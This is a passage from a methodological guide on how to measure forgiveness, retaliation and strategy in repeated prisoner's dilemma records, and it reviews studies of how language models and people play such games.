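One measure is the number of rounds two agents take to return to mutual cooperation after it breaks down. In the example, it broke down in rounds 3, 8, 11 and 17 and returned after 2, 1, 3 and 3 rounds, an average of 2.25. The shortest recovery came when A did not retaliate against a defection. The last breakdown began when A defected unprovoked in round 17. B retaliated in round 18, and A retaliated in round 19. Two Tit-for-Tat players would have kept trading defections indefinitely, but B ended the exchange by cooperating in both rounds 19 and 20.

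Recovery time therefore describes the pair rather than either agent alone. It also can't be fully measured if a match ends before the agents recover. If the match had stopped at round 19, an analyst would know only that the last recovery needed at least three rounds. Leaving out that recovery would make the agents look quicker to recover than they were.

Proportionality compares the amount of punishment with the offence. After each defection by an agent's partner, an analyst counts the agent's own defections until it next cooperates, then divides the total by the number of partner defections. A punished its partner 4 times for 5 defections, and B punished its partner once for 5. These ratios equal their retaliation rates, because neither kept punishing after its partner resumed cooperating. The two measures differ for Grim Trigger. If its partner defects once, in round 3 of a 20-round match,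 Grim Trigger retaliates against one defection out of one, as Tit-for-Tat would, but it punishes that defection 17 times.

Some strategies change the length of their punishments during a match. One called Gradual answers the partner's first defection with one defection, the second with two and the third with three, and cooperates for two rounds after each series. Against five well-spaced defections it defects 15 times, an average of three per defection. That average would hide the escalation, so an analysis should list the length of each punishment in order.

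### How many rounds are enough?

A's P(C|CD) of 0.25 is based on only four moves. If we assume beforehand that every true probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a "uniform prior"), then after k cooperations in n cases the true probability follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. For one cooperation in four this is Beta(2, 4), and its middle 95 per cent runs from about 0.05 to 0.72, so A might forgive almost never or most of the time.

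B's three cooperations in four give a range of 0.28 to 0.95, which overlaps considerably with A's. The single case under DD is nearly worthless, since A's zero cooperations out of one give a range of 0.01 to 0.84.

For larger samples, a standard approximation gives the number of cases needed for a margin of error m around a probability p:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

With p = 0.25 and m = 0.1, n is 72 partner defections. If the partner defects in 5 per cent of rounds, collecting that many takes about 1,440 rounds, or 72 matches like the one between A and B. Halving the margin to 0.05 would quadruple this to about 5,760 rounds. Forgiveness can be measured only after a partner defects, so a long and peaceful record may give a good estimate of an agent's cooperation rate but leave its forgiveness rate unknown.

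The formula also treats the 72 answers as independent, which they rarely are. An agent may react differently to its partner's fifth defection in a match than to the first. It is safer to analyse first defections separately and to use the match rather than the round as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

### Scripted partners

An experimenter can collect the missing cases much faster with a scripted partner, a simple program that defects in rounds the experimenter chooses. A partner that defects in rounds 5, 10 and 15 of a 20-round match produces three tests per match, so 24 matches, or 480 rounds, supply the 72 cases. A single defection followed by cooperation tests whether the agent stops punishing, and two defections in a row test whether it will cooperate with a partner that is still defecting.

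Scripted partners also make comparisons fairer. When two language models play different partners, one may look vengeful only because its partners provoked it more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used 13 scripted strategies in the prisoner's dilemma partly for this reason. Models that play against the same strategy can still face different amounts of provocation, because some strategies respond to the model's own moves. Against Tit-for-Tat, a model that defects early will face far more defections than one that doesn't. Provocation is identical for every model only if the partner's moves are fixed in advance.

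A partner that follows a fixed schedule is less realistic. It will defect in round 10 whether or not the agent forgave it in round 6, so forgiveness can't repair the relationship and retaliation can't deter further defection. An agent that works this out has no reason to do either. Random partners have the same problem. If a partner cooperates at random 90 per cent of the time, defecting earns an average of 4.6 points a round and cooperating earns 2.7. Constant defection therefore earns the most points and isn't necessarily a sign that the agent is unforgiving. Varying the timing of the defections makes a script harder to detect. Partners that respond to what the agent does are more natural, but the experimenter then loses control over how many defections occur.

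### Early results with random partners

In one of the earlier systematic studies of these traits in language models, Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded. Each model played against a random partner that cooperated with a fixed probability, which varied between experiments from 0 to 1. Each match lasted 100 rounds and was repeated 100 times. The models usually saw only the last ten rounds.

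Llama 2 mostly defected against partners that cooperated less than about 60 per cent of the time, and switched to cooperating at rates slightly above that. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it cooperated almost every time. Unlike Tit-for-Tat, no model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once in any condition. However, because the models could not influence these partners, Llama 3 also earned more points by rarely forgiving.

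One of Fontana and colleagues' preliminary tests shows how a forgiveness rate can mislead. Llama 2 played a partner that always defected. When the prompt included ten past rounds, the model learned to defect and kept doing so. With the whole history, it began by defecting but drifted back to cooperation, and after round 50 it always cooperated. A formula would record some fifty rounds of forgiveness. They suspect that the cooperation came from a mixture of a general preference for cooperating and difficulty in using a long prompt.

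### Tournaments with different chances of termination

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with language models and collected almost 32,000 of the models' moves. Most tournaments had 24 players, made up of two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies, which played one another in 276 matches per phase. After each of the five phases, strategies with higher average scores gained copies and those with lower scores lost them. The models could see the payoffs, the probability that the match would end after each round, and up to 20 past rounds.

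The probability that a match would end after each round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so the probability that it would continue was 90, 75 or 25 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the four conditional probabilities a "strategic fingerprint". The table gives them as percentages for the tournaments with the newer models. In the last three rows, the only other players were a program that estimates its opponent's strategy and one that moves at random.

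| Model | Chance of ending | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly other models | 10% | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly other models | 10% | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
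| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly other models | 10% | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

All three models almost always continued mutual cooperation, but differed once it broke down. Gemini rarely cooperated after being exploited, GPT-4o mini did so more often, and Claude did so most of the time. A shorter expected match made Gemini slightly harsher. It made GPT-4o mini more lenient, even though a short match gives less reason to build cooperation with a partner.

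When each round had a 75 per cent chance of ending the match, Gemini almost always defected, and its copies grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated and died out, but its fingerprint in that tournament is based on very little data. Three quarters of matches end before a second round, and no match continued after GPT-4o mini had defected, so there are no figures for P(C|DC) or P(C|DD). It retaliated five times after being exploited, and its reported P(C|CD) of 0.167 matches one cooperation in six cases. With a uniform prior, the 95 per cent credible interval for that probability is 0.04 to 0.58.

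The table gives mixed evidence on whether a fingerprint is a stable trait of the model. The order of the models is consistent, but GPT-4o mini's rate of cooperation after being exploited rose from 15.5 to 47.3 per cent when its partners changed, even though the chance of a match ending stayed the same. Partners also changed within each tournament, as successful strategies multiplied. Each tournament ran only once, so some of the differences may be luck.

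Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, object that these figures are averages of behaviour, not the rule the models followed. A model that sees 20 rounds may forgive a single defection after long cooperation but not forgive a partner that defects often. P(C|CD) averages the two cases, weighted by how often each occurred with the partners in the record. The figures are still useful for predicting how a model will treat similar partners, but unreliable for different ones.

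### Asking the models directly

Pal and colleagues avoided the problem by not collecting the probabilities from play at all. They described the game in neutral terms, with options L and R, told the model what had happened in the previous round and asked for its next move. They put each of the four outcomes, and the opening round, to each model 50 times. This gives equal amounts of data on common and rare situations. For four of the five models, the number of cooperative answers out of 50 was:

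| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

After exploiting its partner, the fifth model, GPT-5, cooperated about half the time (27 out of 50). A record of actual matches would have shown almost none of this behavior. When Pal and colleagues had the five models play one another and told them that the match would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. Those matches alone could not distinguish Claude Sonnet 4, which resumes cooperation after mutual defection, from GPT-4o, which never does.

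The method collects 50 answers to the same question, under settings chosen to make a model's answers nearly deterministic. These answers show that the model responds to this question consistently, but they are not 50 independent observations of how it treats partners. When the prompt added a chance that the match would end after each round, Llama stopped forgiving altogether, even when that chance was only 1 per cent.

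Claude's answers also depended on how much history the question included. When Claude saw only the last round, it cooperated after mutual cooperation 50 out of 50 times. When it saw two rounds, it defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before. The P(C|CC) of 50 out of 50 therefore applies only when Claude can't see earlier rounds.

### Newer comparisons

Jung and colleagues tested five small open models against four scripted partners, two generous and two "extortionate" (designed to take more from cooperation than they give). Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each partner. The conditional cooperation drop averaged 0.49 for three models trained to reason at length before answering, and −0.07 for two ordinary instruction-following models. Of these two, Gemma 3 12B cooperated somewhat less after being exploited (a drop of 0.14), while Llama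 3.1 8B cooperated more (−0.28).

Affonso's study is much broader, with 25 models and 38 games, ten of which he classed as cooperation games. He calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after it had defected, without separating the cases by the model's own last move:

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
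| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The large contrasts between models are informative. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash responded strongly to their partners, while GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did. Affonso's figures don't support the further claim that the Claude models are "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models are "grudge-holders". That claim rests on the Gemini models cooperating less often right after a defection, but Tit-for-Tat never cooperates right after a defection and holds no grudge. A grudge would show in how a model acts after its partner has resumed cooperating, and Affonso's figures mix those rounds with rounds of unbroken mutual cooperation.

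Some of the differences between models are also too small to support a label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated after 4.1 per cent of defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 2.8 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 3,000 partner defections for each model. Affonso ran each frontier model only once against each scripted partner in each game, and the least-tested models in his study played 56 cooperation matches, or roughly 500 responses of any kind. Execution errors in about 4 per cent of rounds could also produce rates this low.

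Llama 3.3 70B gave almost opposite results in the two studies. When its partner had just cooperated, it cooperated in 99 of 100 answers to Pal and colleagues, but only 14.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's matches. Affonso pooled ten different games, showed the model the full history, announced the last round and used a higher temperature, whereas Pal and colleagues asked about one round of one game. Any of these differences might be responsible. To find out which, researchers would have to change them one at a time, with the same model and the same scripted partner.

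## Can the record reveal which strategy an agent follows?

The probabilities in the previous section describe how an agent reacted to the partners it met. A strategy gives a move for every possible history, including those that never came up. An analyst who knew that A followed Tit-for-Tat could predict how A would treat a new partner.

Different strategies often produce the same moves. Against a partner who always cooperates, Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift all cooperate in every round. A record of a thousand such rounds rules out Always Defect, but doesn't show what the agent would do if its partner defected. Economists call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve it.

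When several strategies fit a record equally well, human analysts may guess which one the agent follows. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people who tried to work out strategies from prisoner's dilemma records tended in such cases to pick one that punishes defection.

### Probing with scripted defections

To separate the strategies, an experimenter can use a scripted partner. Here the partner defects in rounds 3 and 6:

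| | Moves in rounds 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| **Scripted partner** | C C D C C D C C |
| Always Cooperate | C C C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-Tat | C C C D C C D C |
| Grim Trigger | C C C D D D D D |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C C C D D D C C |

The partner's first defection separates Always Cooperate, which keeps cooperating, from Tit-for-Tat, which defects once and then returns to cooperation. Grim Trigger and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift both start defecting in round 4 and behave identically until the partner defects a second time. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift then returns to cooperation in round 7, while Grim Trigger keeps defecting.

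Eight rounds are enough if the agent never makes an error. But if an agent defects only in round 4, its record is one move away from both Always Cooperate and Tit-for-Tat. These strategies differ in rounds 4 and 7, so playing the probe three times gives six moves that distinguish them. With a 5 per cent error rate, the chance that three or more of the six are errors is about 0.002. Each probe should be a new match, because a Grim Trigger player defects in every round after its opponent's first defection.

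Romero and Rosokha (2023) describe two ways to find out people's strategies, which are to elicit them directly or to infer them from choices. Pal and colleagues elicited strategies by asking five models for their next move after each possible outcome. Someone who has only a record must infer the strategy, and there are three main methods for this.

### Exact matching

The simplest method is to look for rules that agree with every move. Han and colleagues use the four rules below, which depend only on the previous round. As before, the agent's own move comes first in each outcome.

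| Previous round | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-for-Tat | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first move) | C | D | C | C |
| CC | C | D | C | C |
| CD | C | D | D | D |
| DC | C | D | C | D |
| DD | C | D | D | C |

For each of an agent's ten moves, their program looks up what each rule prescribes after the outcome that actually occurred. It keeps the rules that get all ten moves right, which may be one, several or none. If both agents cooperated throughout, it correctly keeps Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, since no method could separate them on this evidence. The program also counts the rounds in which the agent broke each rule, and the smallest count is the agent's distance from its nearest rule.

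For the 20-round match between A and B, the counts are as follows, with Grim Trigger added:

| Rule | Moves of A it misses | Moves of B it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 2 | 8 |
| Always Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 7 | 9 |
| Grim Trigger | 12 | 13 |
| Always Defect | 15 | 15 |

No rule matches either agent exactly. A is closest to Tit-for-Tat, differing only when it forgave a defection in round 9 and defected unprovoked in round 17. B is closest to Always Cooperate, even though it was usually the first to defect. An agent that follows Always Cooperate but has a 25% chance of defecting by mistake each round behaves just like one that cooperates with 75% probability whatever the other agent does. That describes B well, since B hardly responded to A's moves, but few people would guess it from the name "Always Cooperate". A report of the nearest rule should therefore include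 how far the agent's moves were from that rule.

Exact matching also works poorly when agents make errors. A Tit-for-Tat player with a 5 per cent chance of error in each round has a 60 per cent chance of playing ten rounds without an error, a 36 per cent chance for 20 rounds, and less than a 1 per cent chance for 100. A longer record therefore makes a true Tit-for-Tat player less likely to match the rule. In Han and colleagues' experiment, with payoffs of at least a quarter of the standard size, 53.6 per cent of Qwen3 235B's records matched exactly one rule, compared with 3.5 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

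The distance to the nearest rule is a less strict measure, but it needs a baseline. GPT-5.4 Nano broke its nearest rule in about two rounds out of ten. Two players tossing fair coins would each break theirs in a little over three out of ten on average, because one of the four rules usually fits fairly well by chance.

### The Strategy Frequency Estimation Method

Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* introduced the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which estimates what share of players follows each strategy on a fixed list. The method allows for errors by assuming that every player follows one strategy from the list and departs from it with the same probability ε in every round.

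The analyst first counts, for each player i and each strategy k, the moves that the strategy gets right (h) and the moves it misses (m). If player i really follows strategy k, the probability of the player's record is

Pᵢ(k) = (1 − ε)ʰ × εᵐ

Nobody knows which strategy a player follows, so the analyst averages these probabilities, weighting each strategy by its share πₖ of the population. The computer then searches for the shares, which must add up to 1, and the error rate that make all the records together as likely as possible. In other words, it maximises

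Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ Pᵢ(k) )

The result describes a population. Given a single record, the formula assigns a share of 100 per cent to the strategy that fits best, even if another fits almost as well. Fontana and colleagues used a version that scores each match history separately, then averaged the scores. These scores don't have to add up to 1, and are better read as degrees of resemblance to each strategy.

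When nobody defects, Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift have the same number of misses for every player, so the likelihood in the formula depends only on their combined share. A split of 90, 5, 5 and 0 per cent fits exactly as well as 25 per cent each.

The constant error rate is another weak point. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) notes that the rate does not depend on the payoffs, so a player makes mistakes as often when they greatly reduce the player's payoff as when they barely reduce it. The paper instead uses a model in which players choose an option more often the more they gain from it.

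Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the method by eliciting people's strategies and then trying to recover them from their round-by-round choices. They could do this fairly well, but only under certain conditions. Most of the people had chosen Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger, so a short list of candidate strategies suited them, though it may not suit language models.

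### Does A follow Tit-for-Tat?

The likelihood formula also works for comparing strategies for a single agent. Tit-for-Tat gets 18 of A's moves right and misses 2, so the error rate that suits it best is 2/20, or 0.1. For Always Cooperate, with 5 misses, the best rate is 0.25. The two likelihoods are

Tit-for-Tat: 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0015

Always Cooperate: 0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.000013

A's record is therefore about 115 times likelier under Tit-for-Tat than under Always Cooperate. It is about 630 times likelier than under Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

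The odds that A follows Tit-for-Tat depend on both these ratios and how common the strategy is. If one agent in 100 followed Tit-for-Tat and the other 99 followed Always Cooperate, the odds after seeing A's record would be 115 to 99 in favour of Tit-for-Tat, only slightly better than even. The ratio also changes with the error rate. If the analyst estimated one rate for a whole population, A's record would be 729 times more likely under Tit-for-Tat than under Always Cooperate at a rate of 10 per cent, but only 27 times more likely at 25 per cent.

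A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only the strategies someone thought to include. Pal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 used a rule called Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. Forgiver fails to predict three of A's moves, and Tit-for-Tat is only about seven times more likely than Forgiver. The advantage comes entirely from round 13, the only round in which A moved after both agents had defected. A defected, as Tit-for-Tat prescribes. Forgiver prescribes cooperation, but an agent following it could have defected there by mistake.

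Some rules even fit slightly better than Tit-for-Tat. Suppose A deliberately forgives one defection in five and otherwise slips once in 15 rounds. A's record is about 1.4 times as likely under this rule as under Tit-for-Tat. The new rule has two adjustable numbers instead of one, so such a small improvement is no reason to prefer it, but there is no good reason to reject it either. A's record does show that A tends to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, as we already knew from the conditional probabilities.

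### An experiment with people and GPT-5.2

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) applied the estimation method to people and to the language model they played against. In the first version, from March 2026, 126 people played GPT-5.2, and the comparison data on pairs of people came from an earlier experiment. A later version added two treatments, which brought the total to 234 people. Each person played seven matches, and after each round there was an 80 per cent chance that the match would continue. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0 points.

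In three treatments people knowingly played against GPT-5.2, either without any chat, with a chat before the first round of each match, or with a chat before every round. In the fourth, two people played each other and could chat before every round. The strategies on the list included T2, which punishes a defection for two rounds. The estimated percentages of people using each strategy were:

| | AI partner, no chat | AI partner, one chat | AI partner, chat every round | Human partner, chat every round |
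|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 40.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Always Cooperate | 5.6 | 13.7 | 40.1 | 14.6 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 9.4 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| Grim Trigger | 40.0 | 55.6 | 12.4 | 28.3 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 4.8 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| T2 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| *Rounds after a defection in the same match* | *46.5* | *15.8* | *16.1* | *28.5* |

Communication greatly increased people's cooperation with GPT-5.2, from 48.9 per cent of rounds without chat to 84.1 per cent with a single chat and 84.7 per cent with a chat every round. Always Defect almost disappeared, and that result is fairly reliable because the strategy leaves a distinctive record.

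It is much harder to say which strategies replaced Tit-for-Tat. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who could chat every round cooperated unconditionally with the AI but reciprocated with other people. The fall in Tit-for-Tat is statistically clear, but the higher share of Always Cooperate could be chance (p = 0.06), and even that share is below half. The estimates are so uncertain because only the rounds after a defection help to separate the strategies. Until someone defects, every strategy on the list except Always Defect prescribes cooperation. With an AI partner and chat, less than one round in six came after a defection (last row of the table). Anwar and Georgalos give the same warning.

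Anwar and Georgalos also drew different conclusions about people's attitude to AI in the two versions. In the March version, they found that cooperation with GPT-5.2 levelled off at about 82 per cent, while pairs of people came close to full cooperation, and concluded that people don't trust AI as they trust one another. But the human pairs came from an earlier experiment in which players saw a wrong signal of their partner's move 10 per cent of the time. In the other version, they used human pairs of their own and found slightly less cooperation between people than with the AI (76.3 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance.

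The estimates for GPT-5.2 itself show how misleading strategy shares can be:

| | No chat | One chat | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 90.3% | 47.3% | 64.2% |
| Grim Trigger | 7.5% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Always Cooperate | 0.0% | 5.0% | 23.3% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| T2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.2's apparent drop in forgiveness after a single chat came largely from how people played against it. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine matches out of ten in every treatment, and people usually defected first. Without chat, people defected often, so GPT-5.2 had many chances to show that it resumed cooperating when they did. After a chat they defected much less, and in a short match with a single late defection, Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger may make the same moves to the end. Anwar and Georgalos therefore treat the strategy shares as a description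 of the observed play, not as evidence that the model changed its strategy.

The chats provided some independent evidence of strategy. When GPT-5.2 announced a relevant rule, the rule was reciprocal or punishing 98 per cent of the time, and after a single chat the method assigned about 90 per cent of its play to Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger. Among pairs of people, the method found 39.5 per cent Tit-for-Tat. Nobody had mentioned such a rule, but this only weakly contradicts the estimate because just 3 per cent of their statements contained any rule.

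Announcements were better evidence of cooperation than of punishment. In the games with GPT-5.2, players who had said they would cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. When chats took place every round, players who had threatened to punish a defection followed through in only half of the 108 cases where their partner then defected. These figures combine people and the AI, so we can't tell from them how often GPT-5.2 was bluffing.

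### Classifiers trained on simulated play

A third method uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. Nobody knows a language model's true strategy, so researchers train classifiers on simulated players whose strategies they chose. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues trained theirs on players using Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025).

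They simulated matches with no errors and with a 5 per cent error rate, and described each round by the outcome of the previous one and the player's next move. They then trained several kinds of classifier on these sequences. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, performed best at the 5 per cent error rate and identified the right strategy about 94 per cent of the time. They then applied the LSTM to ten-round matches between older language models, recorded with a testing framework called FAIRGAME.

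The classifier gives a probability for each of the four strategies for each agent. Huynh and colleagues analysed only matches in which one strategy had a probability above 90 per cent for each agent, and set the others aside as possible signs of new kinds of behaviour. In the matches they analysed, Llama 3.1 405B most often matched Win-Stay-Lose-Shift (46.5 per cent), as did GPT-4o (34.1 per cent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly matched Always Cooperate (31.7 per cent) and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift (29.6 per cent). Mistral Large did not match any one strategy clearly more often than the others.

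The 94 per cent accuracy applies to simulated players that follow one of the four strategies. It is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on language models, which may follow none of them. Forgiver, for example, is not one of the four, but it differs from Tit-for-Tat only after mutual defection and from Win-Stay-Lose-Shift only after the agent has exploited its partner. The classifier would have to mislabel Claude Sonnet 4, and might do so with high confidence.

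The confidence cut-off removes some bad guesses, but it also removes many of the agents that fit no strategy on the list. The remaining percentages therefore describe the matches that were easy to label. Huynh and colleagues counted every strategy that fitted a record, so one record could add to several shares. If two strategies explain a record equally well, neither should get a probability above 50 per cent, so any such record that passed the cut-off is a sign of overconfidence.

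Huynh and colleagues also contradict themselves. They conclude that Llama often defaults to Always Defect, but in their results it shows more Win-Stay-Lose-Shift than any other model. Arabic prompts produce the most Always Defect in the results, but in the appendix English prompts do.

In the newer study by Han and colleagues, several of the same researchers used a more cautious procedure. They first find the rules that match an agent's moves exactly, and the classifier can only rank those rules. If no rule matches, the label comes from the classifier alone, as 94.6 per cent of the Tit-for-Tat labels did. The classifier was 98.5 per cent accurate on simulated play like its training data, 93.6 per cent at a 10 per cent error rate and 81.1 per cent at 20 per cent. An error rate of 20 per cent means two wrong moves in ten rounds, which is about how far GPT-5.4 Nano was from its nearest rule.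 Han and colleagues therefore present the labels as resemblances, and write that ten rounds can't establish that a model follows Tit-for-Tat or any other strategy.

### Strategies that aren't on the list

All three methods choose from a list of strategies, and a different list can give a very different answer. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55 per cent of people in one treatment of Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment played Tit-for-Tat. Yves Breitmoser considered a rule called Semi-Grim, which, after a round in which only one player defected, is equally likely to cooperate whichever player it was. He estimated that 90 per cent of the same people used a single version of this rule.

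A list of candidate strategies can be too long. A strategy that consists of A's 20 moves in order fits A's record perfectly, but one could write such a script for any record, so the fit is no evidence that A was following it. Statisticians therefore penalise a model for each extra number they have to estimate. Anwar and Georgalos used such a penalty to choose their list of six strategies. The experiment they built on had used 24, but they worried that their matches were too short to support that many.

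Strategies with longer memory are much harder to identify. A rule that depends only on the last round needs five entries, one for the opening move and one for each outcome, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such rules if moves are never random. A rule that looks back two rounds needs 21 entries, which gives about two million rules. A's record contains only 18 moves with two earlier rounds behind them, and many of those followed the same history, two rounds of mutual cooperation.

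Some models respond to more than the previous round. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to GPT-5, it was willing to cooperate after its partner had exploited it if it had exploited the partner the round before. It seemed to accept the defection as deserved. An analyst who looked only at the previous round would see GPT-5 sometimes forgive and sometimes not, and might attribute the difference to chance.

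One alternative is to drop the list and measure what an agent's moves depend on. Han and colleagues combine the four conditional cooperation probabilities into three contrasts. The first two are

reciprocity = ½ × [P(C|CC) + P(C|DC) − P(C|CD) − P(C|DD)]

persistence = ½ × [P(C|CC) + P(C|CD) − P(C|DC) − P(C|DD)]

Reciprocity measures how much more often an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated. Persistence measures how much more often it cooperates after cooperating itself. Matching, the third contrast, measures how much more often it cooperates after both players made the same move, as Win-Stay-Lose-Shift does. Tit-for-Tat scores 1 for reciprocity and 0 for persistence. A is close to Tit-for-Tat, with scores of 0.83 and 0.08. B scores −0.15 on both, which is near the score of 0 for an agent that ignores the previous round.

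All five models in Han and colleagues' main results showed persistence, and more of it than reciprocity, which was negative for Qwen3. None of the four rules on the researchers' list has any persistence.

However, some of this persistence may come from pooling the records. Suppose a model plays Always Cooperate in half its matches and Always Defect in the other half. It never reacts to anything during a match, but in the pooled records it always repeats its previous move, so its persistence is 1. Han and colleagues told some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish, then pooled the two groups for this analysis. Calculating the contrasts separately for each instruction would show how much persistence remains.

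### Agents with no stable rule

An agent may also choose its moves without any such rule. In the study of DeepSeek's reasoning described earlier, the model tried to work out its opponent's type and then looked for the best reply. An agent that did this well would exploit Always Cooperate and cooperate with Tit-for-Tat, so a classifier would label it Always Defect against the first and Always Cooperate against the second. The agent follows a strategy in the formal sense, since its moves depend on the history, but identifying that strategy would require observing it with a range of partners. An agent could also change its rule during a match, and a single label would then average two kinds of behaviour.

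The best test of a proposed strategy is whether it predicts moves that the analyst didn't use to choose it. Suppose A plays ten rounds against a partner that always defects. Tit-for-Tat predicts one cooperation followed by nine defections. Forgiver predicts alternating cooperation and defection, because it gives the partner another chance after each mutual defection. The predictions differ in rounds 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the analyst would learn more about which rule A follows from this short match than from the single informative move in the original 20 rounds. If A's moves matched neither prediction, the analyst would know that neither rule was right.

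## Can the record show that an agent has changed, or will change, its behaviour?

Strategy drift is a change over time in the rule that produces an agent's moves. A drop in an agent's cooperation rate is poor evidence of drift, because the rate also depends on the partner. In the 20-round match, A cooperated in 93 per cent of the rounds after B cooperated and in 20 per cent of the rounds after B defected. Suppose A keeps these habits and meets two new partners that move at random, one cooperating 90 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. A's expected cooperation rates are

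First partner: 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.86

Second partner: 0.3 × 0.93 + 0.7 × 0.20 ≈ 0.42

A's cooperation rate halves although its strategy stays the same. An analyst who suspects drift should therefore compare the conditional probabilities from the two periods, not the totals.

Even the way an experimenter pairs the players can greatly affect how often they cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of their decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. The language model Phi cooperated less with a fixed partner (28.0 per cent) than with shuffled partners (50.0 per cent), and Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. The pairing might change the conditional probabilities too, since a player who won't meet the same partner again has less reason to retaliate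 or forgive.

### Telling the causes apart

| Possible cause | Sign that points to it | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| A different partner | The total rate changes but the conditional probabilities don't | Both players' moves in order, and who the partner was |
| Learning about the partner | A fresh copy of the agent changes at about the same point against the same partner | The history the agent saw |
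| An approaching last round | The change comes at a fixed distance from the end, and only when the agent knows the length | What the prompt said about length |
| Lost or altered memory | The change starts when an old round leaves the prompt or someone edits a note | The history shown, and any notes |
| A new model version | The same prompts get different answers after a certain date | Full prompts, version, settings and date |
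| Chance | Two samples from the unchanged agent differ just as much | Number of opportunities, and repeated answers to the same prompt |

A strategy, as defined here, covers the whole history of play, so learning doesn't count as drift. For example, an agent might cooperate for five rounds, defect once to see whether its partner retaliates, and then exploit a partner that doesn't. Its moves change sharply, but they all follow from the same rule. Learning can also be very fast. The Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma became mostly honest after one round.

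Defection near the end of a match can also look like drift. Affonso told his models that most matches would last ten rounds. Pooled over his cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, and GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's rate hardly changed (55.6 to 56.9 per cent). Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models, but he accepts that they may not have applied backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation had also dropped earlier, from 100 per cent in round 1 to 70.8 per cent in round 2. Retaliation could explain that drop, because its partners were fixed strategies, some of which open with a defection.

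Agents may learn about endgames over a series of matches. Jung and colleagues test for this by recording the round of the first defection in each match and checking whether it comes earlier in successive matches. They give a match without defection a value one higher than its number of rounds, so that it stays in the data.

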